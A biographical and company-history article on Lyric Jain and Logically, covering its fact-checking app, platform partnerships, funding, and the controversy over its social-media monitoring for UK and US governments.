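# Lyric Jain: from engineering student to founder of Logically

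## Cambridge, MIT and the founding of Logically

Lyric Jain is an Indian-born engineer and businessman who founded Logically, a British company that used software and human analysts to find false information online. He registered it in July 2017, while he was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and began with a news app for the public. According to *From WhatsApp to the World*, a 2023 Stanford University case study by Henkel and Brown, he switched from serving the public to serving social media platforms and governments during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the company moved its fact-checkers into a separate unit, Logically Facts, in April 2023. The company later became insolvent, and administrators, the insolvency practitioners who take charge of a failing company, were appointed on 27 June 2025, according to the London Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators*.

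Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If someone makes up a bogus remedy to fool people, that person is spreading disinformation, while a cousin who forwards it in good faith is spreading misinformation. In 2018 Jain and his interviewers often used the looser phrase "fake news" for both.

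### Childhood, Cambridge and the door lock

Jain was born in Mysore, in southern India. He moved to the UK at 11, according to BusinessCloud's *AI platform fighting fake news could be future of journalism* (2018). Dutta (2018), in *Indian-origin man's new start-up aims to combat 'fake news'*, wrote that Jain was 12 and moved to Solihull, near Birmingham. He later studied engineering at Cambridge, and was 21 and due to graduate that year when BusinessCloud interviewed him in February 2018.

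BusinessCloud also reported that Jain started his first business at 16 by designing the ABS Secure Lock, which it said had since become the benchmark for door locks. In *The saving grace*, an August 2018 article in The Asian Age, Jain said he was studying for his A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, when a friend came home to find the front-door lock snapped. He said the incident showed him that houses needed better locks.

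The problem he described is real. Most British plastic doors have a barrel-shaped lock, the euro cylinder, which is weak around its fixing screw. A burglar who forces the outer end can break the barrel there and reach the cam, the part that works the bolt. Lockshop Warehouse's *ABS Cylinder Advice*, a 2014 leaflet by the lock's maker, Avocet Hardware of Brighouse, West Yorkshire, puts the time needed at as little as 13 seconds. Avocet's remedy was a patented cam that blocks the way in after the barrel has snapped, but the leaflet does not name a designer.

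Jain is not among the inventors on record for Avocet's patents. The company's European patent covers a lock cylinder in which a spring pushes an inner part into the cam once the outer end is gone, so that a burglar cannot turn it but a person inside still can. The Intellectual Property Office's *Opinion 08/24* gives its priority date, in effect the date of the first filing, as 26 June 2008. Jain was then about 12. The European Patent Office's *Lock mechanism* (2011) lists a Russian patent in the same family, *Lock mechanism*, by Rodzhers and Middlbruk (2014). These are evidently John Rogers and Andrew Middlebrook, respelled from the Russian, since those two head the list of Avocet's top inventors in GoodIP's *AVOCET HARDWARE LTD*. The lock was already on sale in March 2010, when a member of a lock-picking forum, Rickthepick (2010), in *new Avocet ABS*, noted its "patented snap secure technology",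 bought one and opened it half an hour after it arrived.

In February 2013, when Jain was 16, a Jain family with businesses across Asia bought Avocet out of administration and invested a further £2.1 million that year, as Bdaily's *Jain family invest £2.1 million in Avocet Hardware* (2013) reported. This was very probably Lyric's family. Bdaily did not mention him, but it quoted a Dr Tinkle Jain as a director of Avocet, and a Dr Tinkle Jain became Logically's company secretary in April 2018, according to Companies House's *THELOGICALLY LTD*. Logically also had its registered office at Avocet's mill in Brighouse.

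He may well have worked on a later version of the lock. Windows Active's *Avocet Hardware*, a trade profile, describes heavy spending on research and product development under the new owners, and GoodIP's list of the firm's filings stops at 2011, so a later patent could name him. But the original anti-snap mechanism was on sale more than two years before he turned 16, and the claim that he designed the lock seems to rest on his own interviews. Dutta, more careful than most, wrote that he "reportedly" designed it.

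### A term or a year at MIT

Accounts of Jain's time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) vary too. BusinessCloud wrote that he studied there for a year. The author's note under his own article, *How can we tackle the epidemic that is fake news?* (Jain, 2018), gives the length as "a term". The Asian Age introduced him as an MIT graduate but later in the same article attributed his move into machine learning to a term there. A later Tech Monitor profile called him a student at the MIT Media Lab.

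A term is better supported than a year because it appears in two places, one of them a note that Jain or his company presumably supplied. A year is still possible.

Tech Monitor reported that Jain was at MIT by the end of 2016, and he told The Asian Age that he did market research there in July 2017, a long time for a one-term stay. Cambridge ran an exchange that sent engineering students to MIT for their third year (Cambridge University Department of Engineering, 2001), and kept it open to engineers after ending it for other students in 2011. The third year of a four-year course ending in 2018 was 2016–17. However, no source places Jain on the exchange, and its students received a transcript of their grades, not a degree. No published source shows that he holds an MIT degree. Henkel and Brown mention only UK degrees, in engineering, finance and computer science.

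### Why he started, and what he built

Jain traces the idea to 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. He compared Facebook news feeds with two friends, one from Cambridge and one visiting from Spain, and was startled by the differences. He told Henkel and Brown that this was his "ultimate 'aha' moment". He described the same worry to BusinessCloud as an echo chamber, in which people following the Brexit debate on Twitter and similar sites saw only opinions like their own. He also cites the experience of his grandmother, who believed a WhatsApp thread that urged her to swap her cancer medication for unproven treatments. He told Tech Monitor that the family probably lost her earlier as a result. Tech Monitor dates this episode to early 2016, but Henkel and Brown write that he noticed health messages on her phone in 2014.

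His prototype tried to deal with both lopsided news feeds, in which every story may be true, and false information, such as the advice given to his grandmother.

Logically started at the Media Lab as a simple tool for spotting misinformation on Facebook, and Henkel and Brown report that Jain's advisers and professors liked it enough to encourage him to form a company. In February 2018, Jain described a fuller system to BusinessCloud, which he said worked as a person would. The program checked where an article had appeared, who wrote it and whether the writer had any expertise in the field. It looked for references to primary sources and for overly emotive language. It also compared the article with official statements and other outlets' coverage, and displayed differing or contradictory reports alongside it so that users could choose what to read. It assessed whether the argument was coherent,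 and used all these checks to predict how accurate the information was likely to be.

Later that year he gave The Asian Age a more technical account of the platform, which used three groups of machine-learning models. One assessed the quality of the source, another looked for inaccurate or misleading claims in the text, and a third tracked how a story spread through social networks. India Global Business' *Combatting fake news, Logically* reported that the platform gathered stories from more than 70,000 web domains, gave each a credibility score and put the most credible at the top, with some human oversight. Jain told Dutta that when a claim was not clearly true or false, the system would not judge it, and would instead show users the range of political views on the claim and the track records of the pundits making it.

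All of that is Jain's description of what the system did or would do. In his article he wrote that the algorithm would pick out fake news "in a matter of seconds", without the hundreds of fact-checkers the job would otherwise take. But neither he nor his interviewers gave an error rate or compared the system with human checkers on the same set of articles. India Global Business mentioned trials then under way with partners and advisers, but reported no results.

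The missing numbers matter because most of the cues he listed are signs of careful journalism, which doesn't guarantee truth. An article can be wrong despite a calm tone and a qualified author, or right without either. Only the comparison with other reports tests the claim itself, and it is least useful when a story is new or when every outlet has copied the same mistake. Sam Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Tech Monitor that asking software of that period to find such articles "with more success than failure is a tall order". At the time of that profile, Logically still gave human fact-checkers the final say.

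### The company and its first money

Jain incorporated the business as The Logically Ltd on 5 July 2017, with share capital of £1, according to Companies House. The Online News Association's *Lyric Jain*, a speaker's biography from 2019, attributes the initial funding to a grant from MIT but gives no amount. It also says he founded the company in response to the 2020 American election, which took place three years after the incorporation, so it is not entirely reliable. Henkel and Brown confirm that MIT gave money early on. They report that the company also received a UK government grant for AI research and development, and that Jain and his family put in their own money throughout.

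By February 2018, Logically had raised £1 million and employed 38 people in the UK, India and the US, according to BusinessCloud. That was a large staff for a student's company with no product on the market. Its first institutional investors arrived only in 2019, so much of the £1 million probably came from Jain's family or private backers, though no published account gives a breakdown.

Jain founded Logically as a for-profit company rather than a charity, although he told Henkel and Brown that for the first 18 to 24 months the team did not want to sell anything, only to find out whether the technology worked. His advisers argued that a for-profit company could move faster, because it could raise more capital and reach more people if it met its early milestones. Jain also wanted independence. He said large donors often influence the opinions of the institutions they fund, and he did not want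 that connection when working with governments and platforms.

Jain was speaking in 2023, when governments and platforms were his customers, so some of this may be hindsight. Not all of it is, because by July 2018 he had told Dutta that he wanted business partners in government, media, advertising and finance. His argument, as Henkel and Brown report it, deals only with donors, but customers can influence opinions too, including governments whose contracts a company depends on.

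According to Jain, the only source for this story, a large platform he has not named offered early on to "acqui-hire" Logically, meaning to buy it mainly for its staff. He recalled that the offer was "pretty appealing to a 22 year old fresh out of university", which would date it to about 2018. But he took it as a sign of how fast the company could grow, and kept it independent.

### Clickbait and censorship

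Jain was critical of the platforms at the time. He told BusinessCloud that a large part of fake news was propaganda, but that another large part came from people who wanted to make money and did not care whether a report was false or which side it helped. They wanted clicks, which sites such as Facebook rewarded. He gave India Global Business the example of teenagers in Macedonia who invented stories favourable to Trump because such stories spread well and paid. Such stories are as much disinformation as state propaganda is, though the motive is profit. Jain wanted the platforms to change how they made their money, and he thought that rewarding clickbait was unhealthy for them as well. He also complained to Dutta that some larger publishers and broadcasters tailored their output to what their audiences already believed.

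Jain told BusinessCloud that the easy way to get rid of fake news would be for Facebook and Twitter "to censor everything too ...", at a cost to freedom of speech. He found it hard to imagine the companies applying a single standard in every country, and he wondered how long the public could go on trusting them, and Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg in particular, to act in its interest. He preferred to teach users that they were seeing false stories and living in a bubble, and he wanted governments to do more of that teaching. His own product would also filter news, but only for people who chose to use it. He told Dutta that it could detect and screen out news that was outright fake and deliberately deceptive.

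## The news app and fact-checking for social media platforms

Jain's first product for the public was a free news app, which came out late. Business Standard's *Indian-origin entrepreneur's UK start-up to combat fake news*, from July 2018, gave the launch date as September for the UK and the US and October for India. Jain presented the app to reporters in New Delhi on 3 April 2019, eight days before voting began in the Indian general election. Business Standard's *Logically launches AI platform to curb fake news* (2019) reported that it ran on Android phones and the web. The app was about six months behind schedule in India, and the election may well explain why it launched there first. British and American users waited longer. The Online News Association's 2019 biography listed the UK launch for that summer and the US launch for later that year.

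### How the app handled a claim

The app combined a news feed with a fact-checking service. Henkel and Brown describe the feed as containing neutral summaries and headlines of news events, with fact-checking built into each item. Software scored the credibility of sources, much as in the system Jain had outlined in 2018. Users could send the fact-checking service a claim, an image or a suspicious WhatsApp message. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, so the forwarded ones gave Logically a view of rumours that "no one has seen before", Jain told Mueller in *5 Q's for Lyric Jain, Founder and CEO of Logically*.

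The fullest account of that service is Logically's May 2020 application to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a Poynter Institute body that certifies fact-checkers against a code of principles. Raymond Joseph reviewed the application as the outside assessor. One of the claims in the application came from that spring's lockdown in Michigan: "Governor Gretchen Whitmer has banned public from growing their own food".

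WIRED reported in August 2020 that Logically's software first compared each new claim with a database of earlier fact-checks and scored how likely it was to be accurate, based on past claims and the source's credibility. Logically's account of the Whitmer claim doesn't mention a score, so readers can follow only the human steps.

The claim first had to be checkable. Supervisors could reject a submission that asserted nothing, that depended on taste or faith, or that they thought it irresponsible to engage with. This claim qualified because it was a plain statement about a public order. A researcher would then try to trace such a claim to its origin and look for primary sources on both sides. The finished check listed these sources under "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". The staff found general lockdown orders but no official statement or local news report of a limit on gardening, and they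 judged the claim false.

A supervisor also gave each check up to five stars for interest, rigour, style, importance and potential impact. A check needed three stars to go back to the user and four to appear in the public library on Logically's website. The Whitmer check was in the library, so it presumably received at least four.

The verdict was too strong. A reader pointed out that the state's restrictions had closed several areas of garden centres, including the plant nurseries. Logically changed its verdict to "misleading", because the rules made growing food harder but did not ban it. The corrections system worked, but the review before publication had missed the mistake. The staff had treated a lack of news reports as evidence, which is risky when an order is only days old.

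Logically told the IFCN that in six months it had received 42 correction requests, counted 27 of them as substantive, and published corrections in 17 cases. Its own staff prompted another 13 corrections. The total of 30 is hard to judge without the number of checks completed in the same period. Joseph wrote that corrections had since fallen dramatically, but he relied on Logically's statement that its wider editorial team had corrected nothing since March 2020. Logically was answering a question about the parent company's corrections policy, not its fact-checks, and Whitmer's garden-centre order dates from April.

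Logically also argued that bias was unlikely because users chose almost all the claims. This is partly right, since staff could not simply ignore claims that embarrassed one party. But users have political views too, and staff still decided, through the star ratings, which verdicts the public would see.

### How many people used it

The published user figures are hard to reconcile. A 2019 count gave 43,000 downloads. In August 2020 WIRED reported about 20,000 regular users, and that autumn Sifted reported more than 100,000 downloads, mostly in the US. Yet Henkel and Brown, who interviewed Jain in 2023, write that the app gained hundreds of thousands of daily users early in the pandemic and that live fact-checks of the 2020 presidential debates drew a quarter of a million people.

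Downloads count everyone who has ever installed an app, so its daily users cannot outnumber them. "More than 100,000" is only a minimum, but a young company is unlikely to have given that figure if several times as many people had been opening its app every day that spring. Jain may have been counting visitors to the website, or overstating a brief peak from memory. Figures from the time suggest that the app had tens of thousands of regular users at most in mid-2020.

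Jain's explanation for giving up on the app is easier to accept. People came during elections and other crises and left afterwards, and the team could not get them to stay. Money was very probably a reason too. The app was free, and Logically had promised to check every suitable claim, so each new user added to the wage bill without bringing in revenue. No published figures show how many users would have paid.

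By Henkel and Brown's dates, Logically changed direction around the end of 2020, but Jain did not withdraw the app then. According to Joseph's *Logically* (2021), its users were still sending in most of the claims in July 2021, and the app was still available when Joseph assessed the company for a third time in October 2022. From August 2020 to June 2022, the company also offered a browser extension for checking articles. In 2020 and 2021, Logically said it wanted to build a business that would serve media institutions, businesses and individuals. In 2022, its stated goals were to serve the public interest, media institutions and technology companies. By then its staff were choosing claims themselves as well as taking them from users.

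### The pastor and GhostEzra

Logically drew more attention in these years for its investigations than for its app. On 28 March 2020, a recording appeared on YouTube in which a "Pastor Jonathan" claimed to have run Vodafone's largest business unit. He linked Covid-19 to 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. Five days later the video was no longer on YouTube, but copies kept spreading, and Logically (2020) wrote that such stories had contributed to vandalism of at least 20 British phone masts.

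Logically's investigators first mapped how the recording had spread, but this did not identify the speaker. They then narrowed the list of possible speakers by comparing the voice with videos of preachers. The team found him on LinkedIn by searching for variants of "Jonathan", which others had assumed was an alias, alongside church titles and telecoms firms. The Guardian, which worked with Logically on the story, named him as Jonathon James, a pastor from Luton. He had been a Vodafone salesman in 2014, before the company was making its 5G plans, according to Mobile News.

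Logically credited the identification to its blend of artificial and human intelligence, but people made it by hand, and Logically described using no software beyond ordinary searching. Sifted nonetheless wrote that the app had "made headlines" for exposing a former Vodafone executive, which overstated both the app's role and the salesman's seniority.

The second case concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Satan-worshipping paedophiles secretly control the Democratic Party. In August 2021 Logically's researchers identified GhostEzra, one of its most popular and most antisemitic promoters, as Robert Randall Smart of Boca Raton, Florida. He had more than 330,000 followers on the messaging service Telegram, according to VICE News' *One of QAnon's Most Antisemitic Influencers Is Actually a 39-Year-Old Baptist*.

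The evidence came from GhostEzra's own posts. By changing the exposure of one photograph, the researchers revealed family pictures above a television, and the same television appeared in a photograph of Smart on his wife's Facebook page. They used petrol prices and the times of his posts to locate a filling station in Boca Raton. A screenshot of a livestream showed him logged in as "Robert S…". Together these clues are strong evidence that Smart was GhostEzra, though none proves it alone. Smart did not respond to VICE News. CBS News reported that he later posted infrequently, though the channel remained one of the largest QAnon forums on Telegram.

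Identifying the pastor helped to test his claim, because he had asked people to believe him on the basis of a job he said he had held. GhostEzra's propaganda was false regardless of who wrote it. Naming him held a man with a large audience to account, which is a reasonable aim for journalists but goes beyond fact-checking. It was also good publicity for Logically. Jain told Henkel and Brown that demonstrating its abilities was one of the company's best forms of marketing, and that it paid for its public investigations itself.

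### Jain's changing view of automation

In 2018 Jain wrote about an algorithm that would do the work of hundreds of fact-checkers, and in 2020 he still hoped that fact-checking would become fully automatic. Logically then employed 27 fact-checkers, and Joseph understood from the 2020 application that the technology was not meant to replace them.

Jain divided the work between software and people differently when he spoke to Mueller, after Logically had begun working for TikTok. He said software could find threats by itself, but automating the response to them would be "fairly irresponsible". He also admitted that the system, though good with text, was fairly limited with images. In July 2022 he told the BBC that a technology-only approach had clear limits and that it was "essential in our view to have experts be central to our decision making".

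Jain's emphasis had moved a long way in two years, though his hope for the future did not strictly contradict his rule for the present. By 2023 Henkel and Brown were describing the combination of people and software as an "almost philosophical belief" that went back to the prototype, but that belief is hard to find in what Jain wrote in 2018.

### Working for TikTok and Facebook

The IFCN certified Logically in July 2020. The IFCN's badge covers non-partisanship, openness about sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections (*Logically Facts*, IFCN, 2023). Joseph, who had never before assessed a for-profit company for the network, judged Logically on these points by reading its policies and sampling its published checks. He did not calculate an error rate. At his request, Logically added a plain statement of which claims it could check and made its rules on editorial independence easier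 to find.

Those rules kept editorial staff out of commercial discussions. The senior editor reported to Jain on other matters but had the final say on editorial ones until an editorial board could take over. Logically promised that this would happen by the end of 2020. It repeated the promise of a board in the same passage of the August 2021 assessment, but without the date.

Logically later hired Baybars Örsek to run its fact-checking. Örsek had been the IFCN's executive director since 2019, so he led the network when it first certified Logically, as the company's announcement of his appointment shows. The two organisations were close, although Joseph carried out the assessments and there is no published evidence that Örsek influenced them.

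TikTok announced its partnership with Logically in February 2021. Hernandez (2021), in *New prompts to help people consider before they share*, wrote that Logically would help determine whether videos in the UK were false or misleading. TikTok would remove videos that proved false, and flag and limit the spread of those that fact-checkers could not confirm. That July, Logically (2021) announced a similar UK partnership with Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta.

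A fact-checker gives a social media platform a verdict, and the platform decides what happens to the post. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* describes this process. A moderator who suspects a video contains misinformation first looks for the claim in a database of earlier fact-checks. If the claim is new or borderline, it goes to an outside organisation, which rates it true, false or unsubstantiated. The moderator then applies TikTok's rules.

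On Facebook, a verdict leads more directly to a penalty. Posts reach the fact-checkers when users report them or Facebook's software flags them, according to TechRadar's *Facebook employs UK fact-checkers to flag fake news*, which described the start of the UK scheme in 2019. When Logically rated a post false, Facebook would sharply reduce its distribution, put a warning label on it and notify anyone who tried to share it. Logically's *Report March 2025* (2025) maintains that the company does not "conduct any policing actions". That is formally right, since Facebook set and applied the penalties, but Logically knew that a "false" rating would trigger them.

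Mistakes were more harmful on social media platforms than in the app. When Logically wrongly rated the Whitmer claim false, it misinformed the user who had asked and anyone who read the library. The same error on Facebook would have reduced the audience for other people's posts.

The work was also in tension with what Jain had said in 2018, when he warned against platforms censoring too aggressively and preferred to let people choose their own filter. TikTok's users had not chosen Logically, and TikTok would delete videos based on Logically's findings. Jain still held part of his earlier view, though, and told Mueller that not every piece of misinformation needed to be removed from the internet.

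Logically's fact-checking unit became a separate business, Logically Facts, in April 2023. It worked in four languages at the start, with eight more planned by August, and Logically (2023) named Meta and TikTok as users. Henkel and Brown explain the split as a way to separate work for platforms from work for governments, which by then bought a monitoring service from the parent company. Taking fees from platforms created another conflict, because Jain wanted Logically to help regulators hold platforms to account. He had compared its future role to that of the credit-rating agencies S&P and Moody's, which take fees from the borrowers they rate. Logically Facts' *About us* calls the new business an Irish-registered "independent subsidiary", so it could have its own managers and contracts but still belonged to Logically.

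### Money, staff and honours

The first institutional investors were Mercia, which managed a public-backed fund for northern England, and XTX Ventures, an arm of the trading firm XTX Markets. They put in £1 million and £1.5 million respectively. Henkel and Brown write that both investors wanted to understand how misinformation affected financial markets, and that Covid then became the more urgent problem. Henkel and Brown date the investment to 2019. FinSMEs (2020) reported it in July 2020, but Logically had already disclosed it to the IFCN that May.

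Jain's family paid for much of the rest. In the 2020 application, Logically named two "family businesses", Eliza Tinsley and Avocet Hardware, as sources of his money, which makes it almost certain that the Jains who bought the lock-maker were his relatives. The company also said in the application that Avocet had no financial stake in Logically. These statements can both be true if Jain took money out of Avocet and invested it in his own name.

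The Hindu BusinessLine reported in August 2019 that Logically was about to raise $7 million. Business Insider reported the largest round, $24 million, in July 2022. Amazon's Alexa Fund and the private equity firm Vitruvian Partners took part.

| Date | Funding | Staff | Locations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £1 million to date | 38 | UK, India, US | BusinessCloud |
| August 2019 | $7 million round planned | About 70 | UK, India | BusinessLine |
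| May 2020 | £2.5 million from Mercia and XTX | 74, including 27 fact-checkers | Two offices in the UK, two in India; some staff in Germany | Joseph |
| Undated, after the £2.5 million round | £7.5 million seed funding in total | More than 100 | Brighouse, London, Mysore, Bangalore | StateUp |
| July 2021 | No new investors named | 130, including 24 fact-checkers | UK, India, rest of Europe | Joseph |
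| July–September 2022 | $24 million round | 175 in July; over 187 by September, including 31 in fact-checking | UK, India, US, rest of Europe | Business Insider, BBC, Joseph |
| 2023 | About $37 million to date | About 200 | Offices in the UK, US and India | Henkel and Brown for funding and offices |

The funding totals conflict. The £1 million from 2018 and the £2.5 million from Mercia and XTX add up to less than half of StateUp's £7.5 million. Family money may account for the difference, or the planned $7 million round may have raised only part of that amount. Henkel and Brown's total, minus the 2022 round, is $13 million, or roughly £10 million, which is more than StateUp's figure. Grants and differing exchange rates could explain some of that gap, but there is no public breakdown to confirm this.

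The staff figures are more consistent. Joseph wrote in 2021 that he was impressed by the growth in dedicated fact-checkers, but by Logically's count their number had fallen from 27 to 24. Their share of the staff fell from more than a third in 2020 to about a sixth in 2022, so nearly all the staff growth was in other work. In September 2022, after the Amazon round, Jain was still the company's only "person with significant control", the term in British company law for someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or has similar power.

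Forbes put Jain on its 30 Under 30 Europe list for 2020, in the Social Entrepreneurs category. According to a biography from Bridge India, the magazine Ozy counted him among 100 people who defined 2020, and CogX, a London technology festival, named him Enterprise CXO Leader of the Year in 2021. Also in 2021, Fast Company listed Logically among the most innovative businesses in artificial intelligence, and CogX gave the company a prize as a rising star.

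Editors and judges choose the winners of such awards for promise, influence and novelty, and rely heavily on nominations and on what companies tell them. They do not recheck a sample of Logically's verdicts, so the awards don't show how accurate those verdicts are. Logically still listed Jain's CogX award on its transparency page, and in 2022 it cited the award to the IFCN in answer to a question about the company's legal status.

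## Monitoring work for governments and the dispute over it

While some of Logically's staff rated posts for Facebook and TikTok, others monitored social media for governments. They used Logically Intelligence, a platform the company sold to public bodies and other organisations. Users of the news app submitted claims and received verdicts, whereas government clients received regular reports on what other people were posting, usually without the posters' knowledge.

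### How Logically Intelligence worked

Logically said its platform collected "all public posts on major social media platforms", along with material from hundreds of thousands of outlets, according to The Daily Telegraph's *Artificial Intelligence firm helped United Kingdom to spy on social media* (2023). In a British government catalogue of software suppliers, Logically also offered to combat harmful content on "open, closed and darkweb networks". The entry lists Jain as the contact and a price of £8,000 to £500,000 per unit per month.

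According to the same entry, software then sorted the material, looking for false claims, threats against people or buildings, automated accounts (bots) and "sock puppets", which are accounts whose owners pretend to be someone else. Logically grouped what it found into narratives, its word for sets of posts or articles that make the same claim or push the same story. The client could follow these on a dashboard or in reports. The entry also lists fact-checking, "take-downs" and referral to law enforcement as possible "countermeasures".

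Around the time of Washington State's August 2023 primary, election staff in King County, which includes Seattle, replaced a vote-counting server. The local Republican Party complained that nobody had told its observers, and posted a link to a television report about the replacement. Logically included that post in a September alert to the state's Secretary of State, who oversees elections. Logically warned that the narrative could "degrade confidence" in the count and "generate calls for changes to elections procedures", as GovTech's *Washington Politicians Debate Fight Against Misinformation* reported.

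In the radio interview *Efforts to track election misinformation in Washington and Oregon raise GOP backlash* (DiCarlo, 2023), Jim Brunner, a Seattle Times reporter who had read some of the alerts, said that some people commenting on the server claimed, without evidence, that officials were installing software to make the Democrat win. Others said only that the county should do better, and the county agreed that it should have communicated better.

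Logically grouped posts by subject, so a single narrative could contain both a false accusation and a fair complaint. A post did not have to be false to appear in an alert, and much of the later dispute is about this. The catalogue entry lists the share of correct classifications as something Logically could measure for a client, but gives no figure.

### The British contracts

Logically's first known contract with the British government came from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The award notice, *Disinformation Analytical Support* (2021), describes three months of analysis of "potentially harmful disinformation online", starting in January 2021. DCMS shortened the usual bidding period, saying the pandemic made the need urgent. Ten companies bid. Price counted for 30% of the score, skills and methodology for 20% each, and data protection and quality assurance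 for 5% each. DCMS concluded the contract with Logically, worth £340,800 in total, on 23 December 2020.

The £340,800 probably covers six months. DCMS had capped the first three months at £200,000, with an option to extend for three more, and half of £340,800 is £170,400, which is under that cap. Some accounts give £400,000 for this contract, but that was the department's estimate before the award.

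In March 2022 the department invited bids for a larger contract, worth an estimated £500,000 over ten months. DCMS's *Mis/Disinformation Monitoring and Analysis Services* (2022) called for a supplier to monitor English-language social media, and bidders had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the detailed requirements. The title now included misinformation as well as disinformation, so the work explicitly covered honest mistakes.

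The notice came out before anyone had bid, so it does not name a winner. Logically very probably won. The Telegraph described the company's later duties as supporting "cross-government efforts to build a comprehensive picture" of harmful falsehoods, which is almost word for word what the tender asked for. But DCMS bought this service repeatedly, so the phrase could come from another round.

By June 2023, according to the Telegraph, Logically had received more than £1.2 million for its work for DCMS. The two contracts above add up to £840,800, or about £1 million with VAT, so there was presumably at least one more contract or extension. The Department of Health and Social Care had a separate deal with Logically, worth up to £1.4 million, to watch for threats to prominent people in the vaccine service.

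### What Logically sent to officials

Logically did its DCMS work for the Counter Disinformation Unit, a government team that took its pandemic form in March 2020. The Telegraph obtained documents showing that Logically regularly sent the unit "Covid-19 Mis/Disinformation Platform Terms of Service Reports". As the newspaper noted, the title suggests the aim was to find posts that broke the platforms' own rules.

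Some of the posts in these reports were ordinary criticism. Logically logged a post by Alexandre de Figueiredo, the lead statistician at the Vaccine Confidence Project, which studies public trust in vaccines. He had published work on how vaccine passports, certificates for entering venues, could damage that trust. Logically also logged a tweet by Mark Johnson of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch that linked to a petition against vaccine passports, according to the group's *Private Wires* (2024). A petition asks for a change of policy, so linking to one is hardly misinformation unless its text contains a false claim.

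Big Brother Watch made a wider case against the government's units in its 2023 report *Ministry of Truth*. According to the report's summary, contractors received more than £1 million to search for apparent breaches of platform rules and pass them to officials. The summary also lists politicians, academics and journalists whose criticism of the government was recorded in official files. Logically was not responsible for all of this. Some of the best-known names, including the MP David Davis and the columnist Peter Hitchens, appeared in the files of a different team, the Rapid Response Unit, and soldiers from the army's 77th Brigade also collected tweets.

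A Logically spokesman defended the practice, telling the Telegraph that "context matters" and that a report could include accurate content if there was evidence, or the potential, for someone to "weaponise" the narrative. He added that the details people obtained under data laws often left out the reason for flagging a post. This last point is fair, since people who request their own data may see only part of a report. The argument for including accurate content is weaker, because opponents of a policy could "weaponise" almost any popular criticism of it. Nadhim Zahawi, a former minister, instead told the Telegraph that someone had included the de Figueiredo tweet by mistake.

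A public report by Logically suggests that the choice of posts went beyond occasional mistakes. The 21-page report on Covid disinformation in the UK repeatedly discussed "anti-lockdown" sentiment. It cited hashtags calling for the dismissal of Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, the government's chief scientific and medical advisers, as evidence of "a strong disdain for expert advice". Such disdain is an opinion, though it may be an unwise one. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) later called the official definitions "expansive, and highly subjective".

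The government's fullest reply is in a letter that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, sent when closing a case about the unit. According to ICO (2023), the department then in charge of the unit said that it used only publicly available information, anonymised personal data wherever possible and studied "overall narratives and trends", not individual posts. It also said that it typically kept personal data for no more than two years and oversaw its contractor, which the letter does not name. The regulator accepted this and took no further action.

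The letter is reassuring about data protection, but the regulator relied on the department's account and did not consider free speech. The claim about overall trends also fits poorly with reports that logged individual tweets by people Logically could identify.

Gavin Millar KC, a barrister who wrote a legal commentary for Big Brother Watch's report, thought the units' interference with free expression was "likely to have been unlawful" in many cases. He told the Law Gazette that he saw no clear statutory basis for it, and that "suppressing disagreement with government policy is not a lawful aim". He was giving an opinion for a campaign group, and his argument is strongest where officials tried to restrict a post rather than only read it.

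Logically also had an ethics board. According to the company's catalogue entry, the board and the security team signed off every new feature of the platform. The entry does not name the board's members. In that role, the board could reject an intrusive tool but would not necessarily see the posts that analysts chose to report.

The unit continued after the controversy under a new name, the National Security Online Information Team. By February 2025 it had another supplier as well, the British company Faculty AI. *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025) reproduced a Telegraph report that Faculty AI had a £2.3 million contract for monitoring software.

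### Flagging, referral and removal

Flagging a post to officials, asking a platform to review it and removing it are separate steps, though critics often call all of them censorship. A company can flag a post without anyone asking the platform to review it, and the platform, which alone can remove the post, can review it and leave it up.

The documents show that Logically flagged lawful posts to British officials, and leave little doubt that the government asked platforms to act on some content. The department told the regulator that it encouraged social media companies to "consistently enforce their terms of service", and Big Brother Watch found that the units used special relationships with the companies to recommend removals. But nothing published shows that officials referred Johnson's or de Figueiredo's tweet to Twitter.

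Logically sometimes asked platforms to remove content itself, if its sales material is accurate. *British AI Firm Helped Censor Activists and Journalists* (Fang, 2024) quotes a company pitch about its work during the UK's 2021 local elections. Logically claimed to have found coordinated attempts to manipulate narratives and reported them to technology companies for removal. Companies exaggerate in pitches, and a network of fake accounts is a more reasonable target than a campaigner's tweet, but the company's own account is that it sought removals.

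None of these documents shows that a post was removed after appearing in one of Logically's government reports. Fang, an American investigative journalist, goes beyond his evidence when he describes the company's product as one that "removes content from social media". But outsiders cannot rule out removals, because the British government kept its exchanges with platforms secret, arguing that publishing them would help hostile actors.

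### Oregon and "malinformation"

In the United States, Logically hired Brian Murphy, a former FBI agent who had led the intelligence branch of the Department of Homeland Security. Fang reports that Murphy met military and other government officials after he joined, and that many of them later bought or tried the platform. In a July 2023 podcast, Murphy said that the government had a major role in countering disinformation but "cannot be out in front". He wanted law enforcement and intelligence agencies to share tips with social media companies, researchers and the press. Fang believes Logically is carrying out that plan. Murphy's remarks support the worry that officials could use a private company to do what the US Constitution stops them from doing openly, but they are not evidence that Logically was used this way.

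Fang cites Pentagon records of the company's subcontract for US Special Operations Command in 2022 and 2023, its research for the Department of Homeland Security on gaming culture and radicalisation, and a proposal describing a pilot in which Chicago police would analyse local rap music to predict violence.

Logically's proposal to Oregon for the 2022 midterm elections caused more trouble. The company offered to check claims against a "single source of truth database" that relied on government data. Using government data is sensible for checking a false polling date, but circular for checking a claim that the government made a mistake. Logically also offered to deal with malinformation, meaning accurate information said to cause harm through how it is used or presented.

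The idea is reasonable in some cases. In December 2020 a website published the photographs and home addresses of election workers, including Washington's elections director, and called them "enemies of the people". The addresses may have been correct, but publishing them was plainly a threat. The idea becomes a problem when the harm is a loss of trust, because an accurate story about an official's mistake can cause that too.

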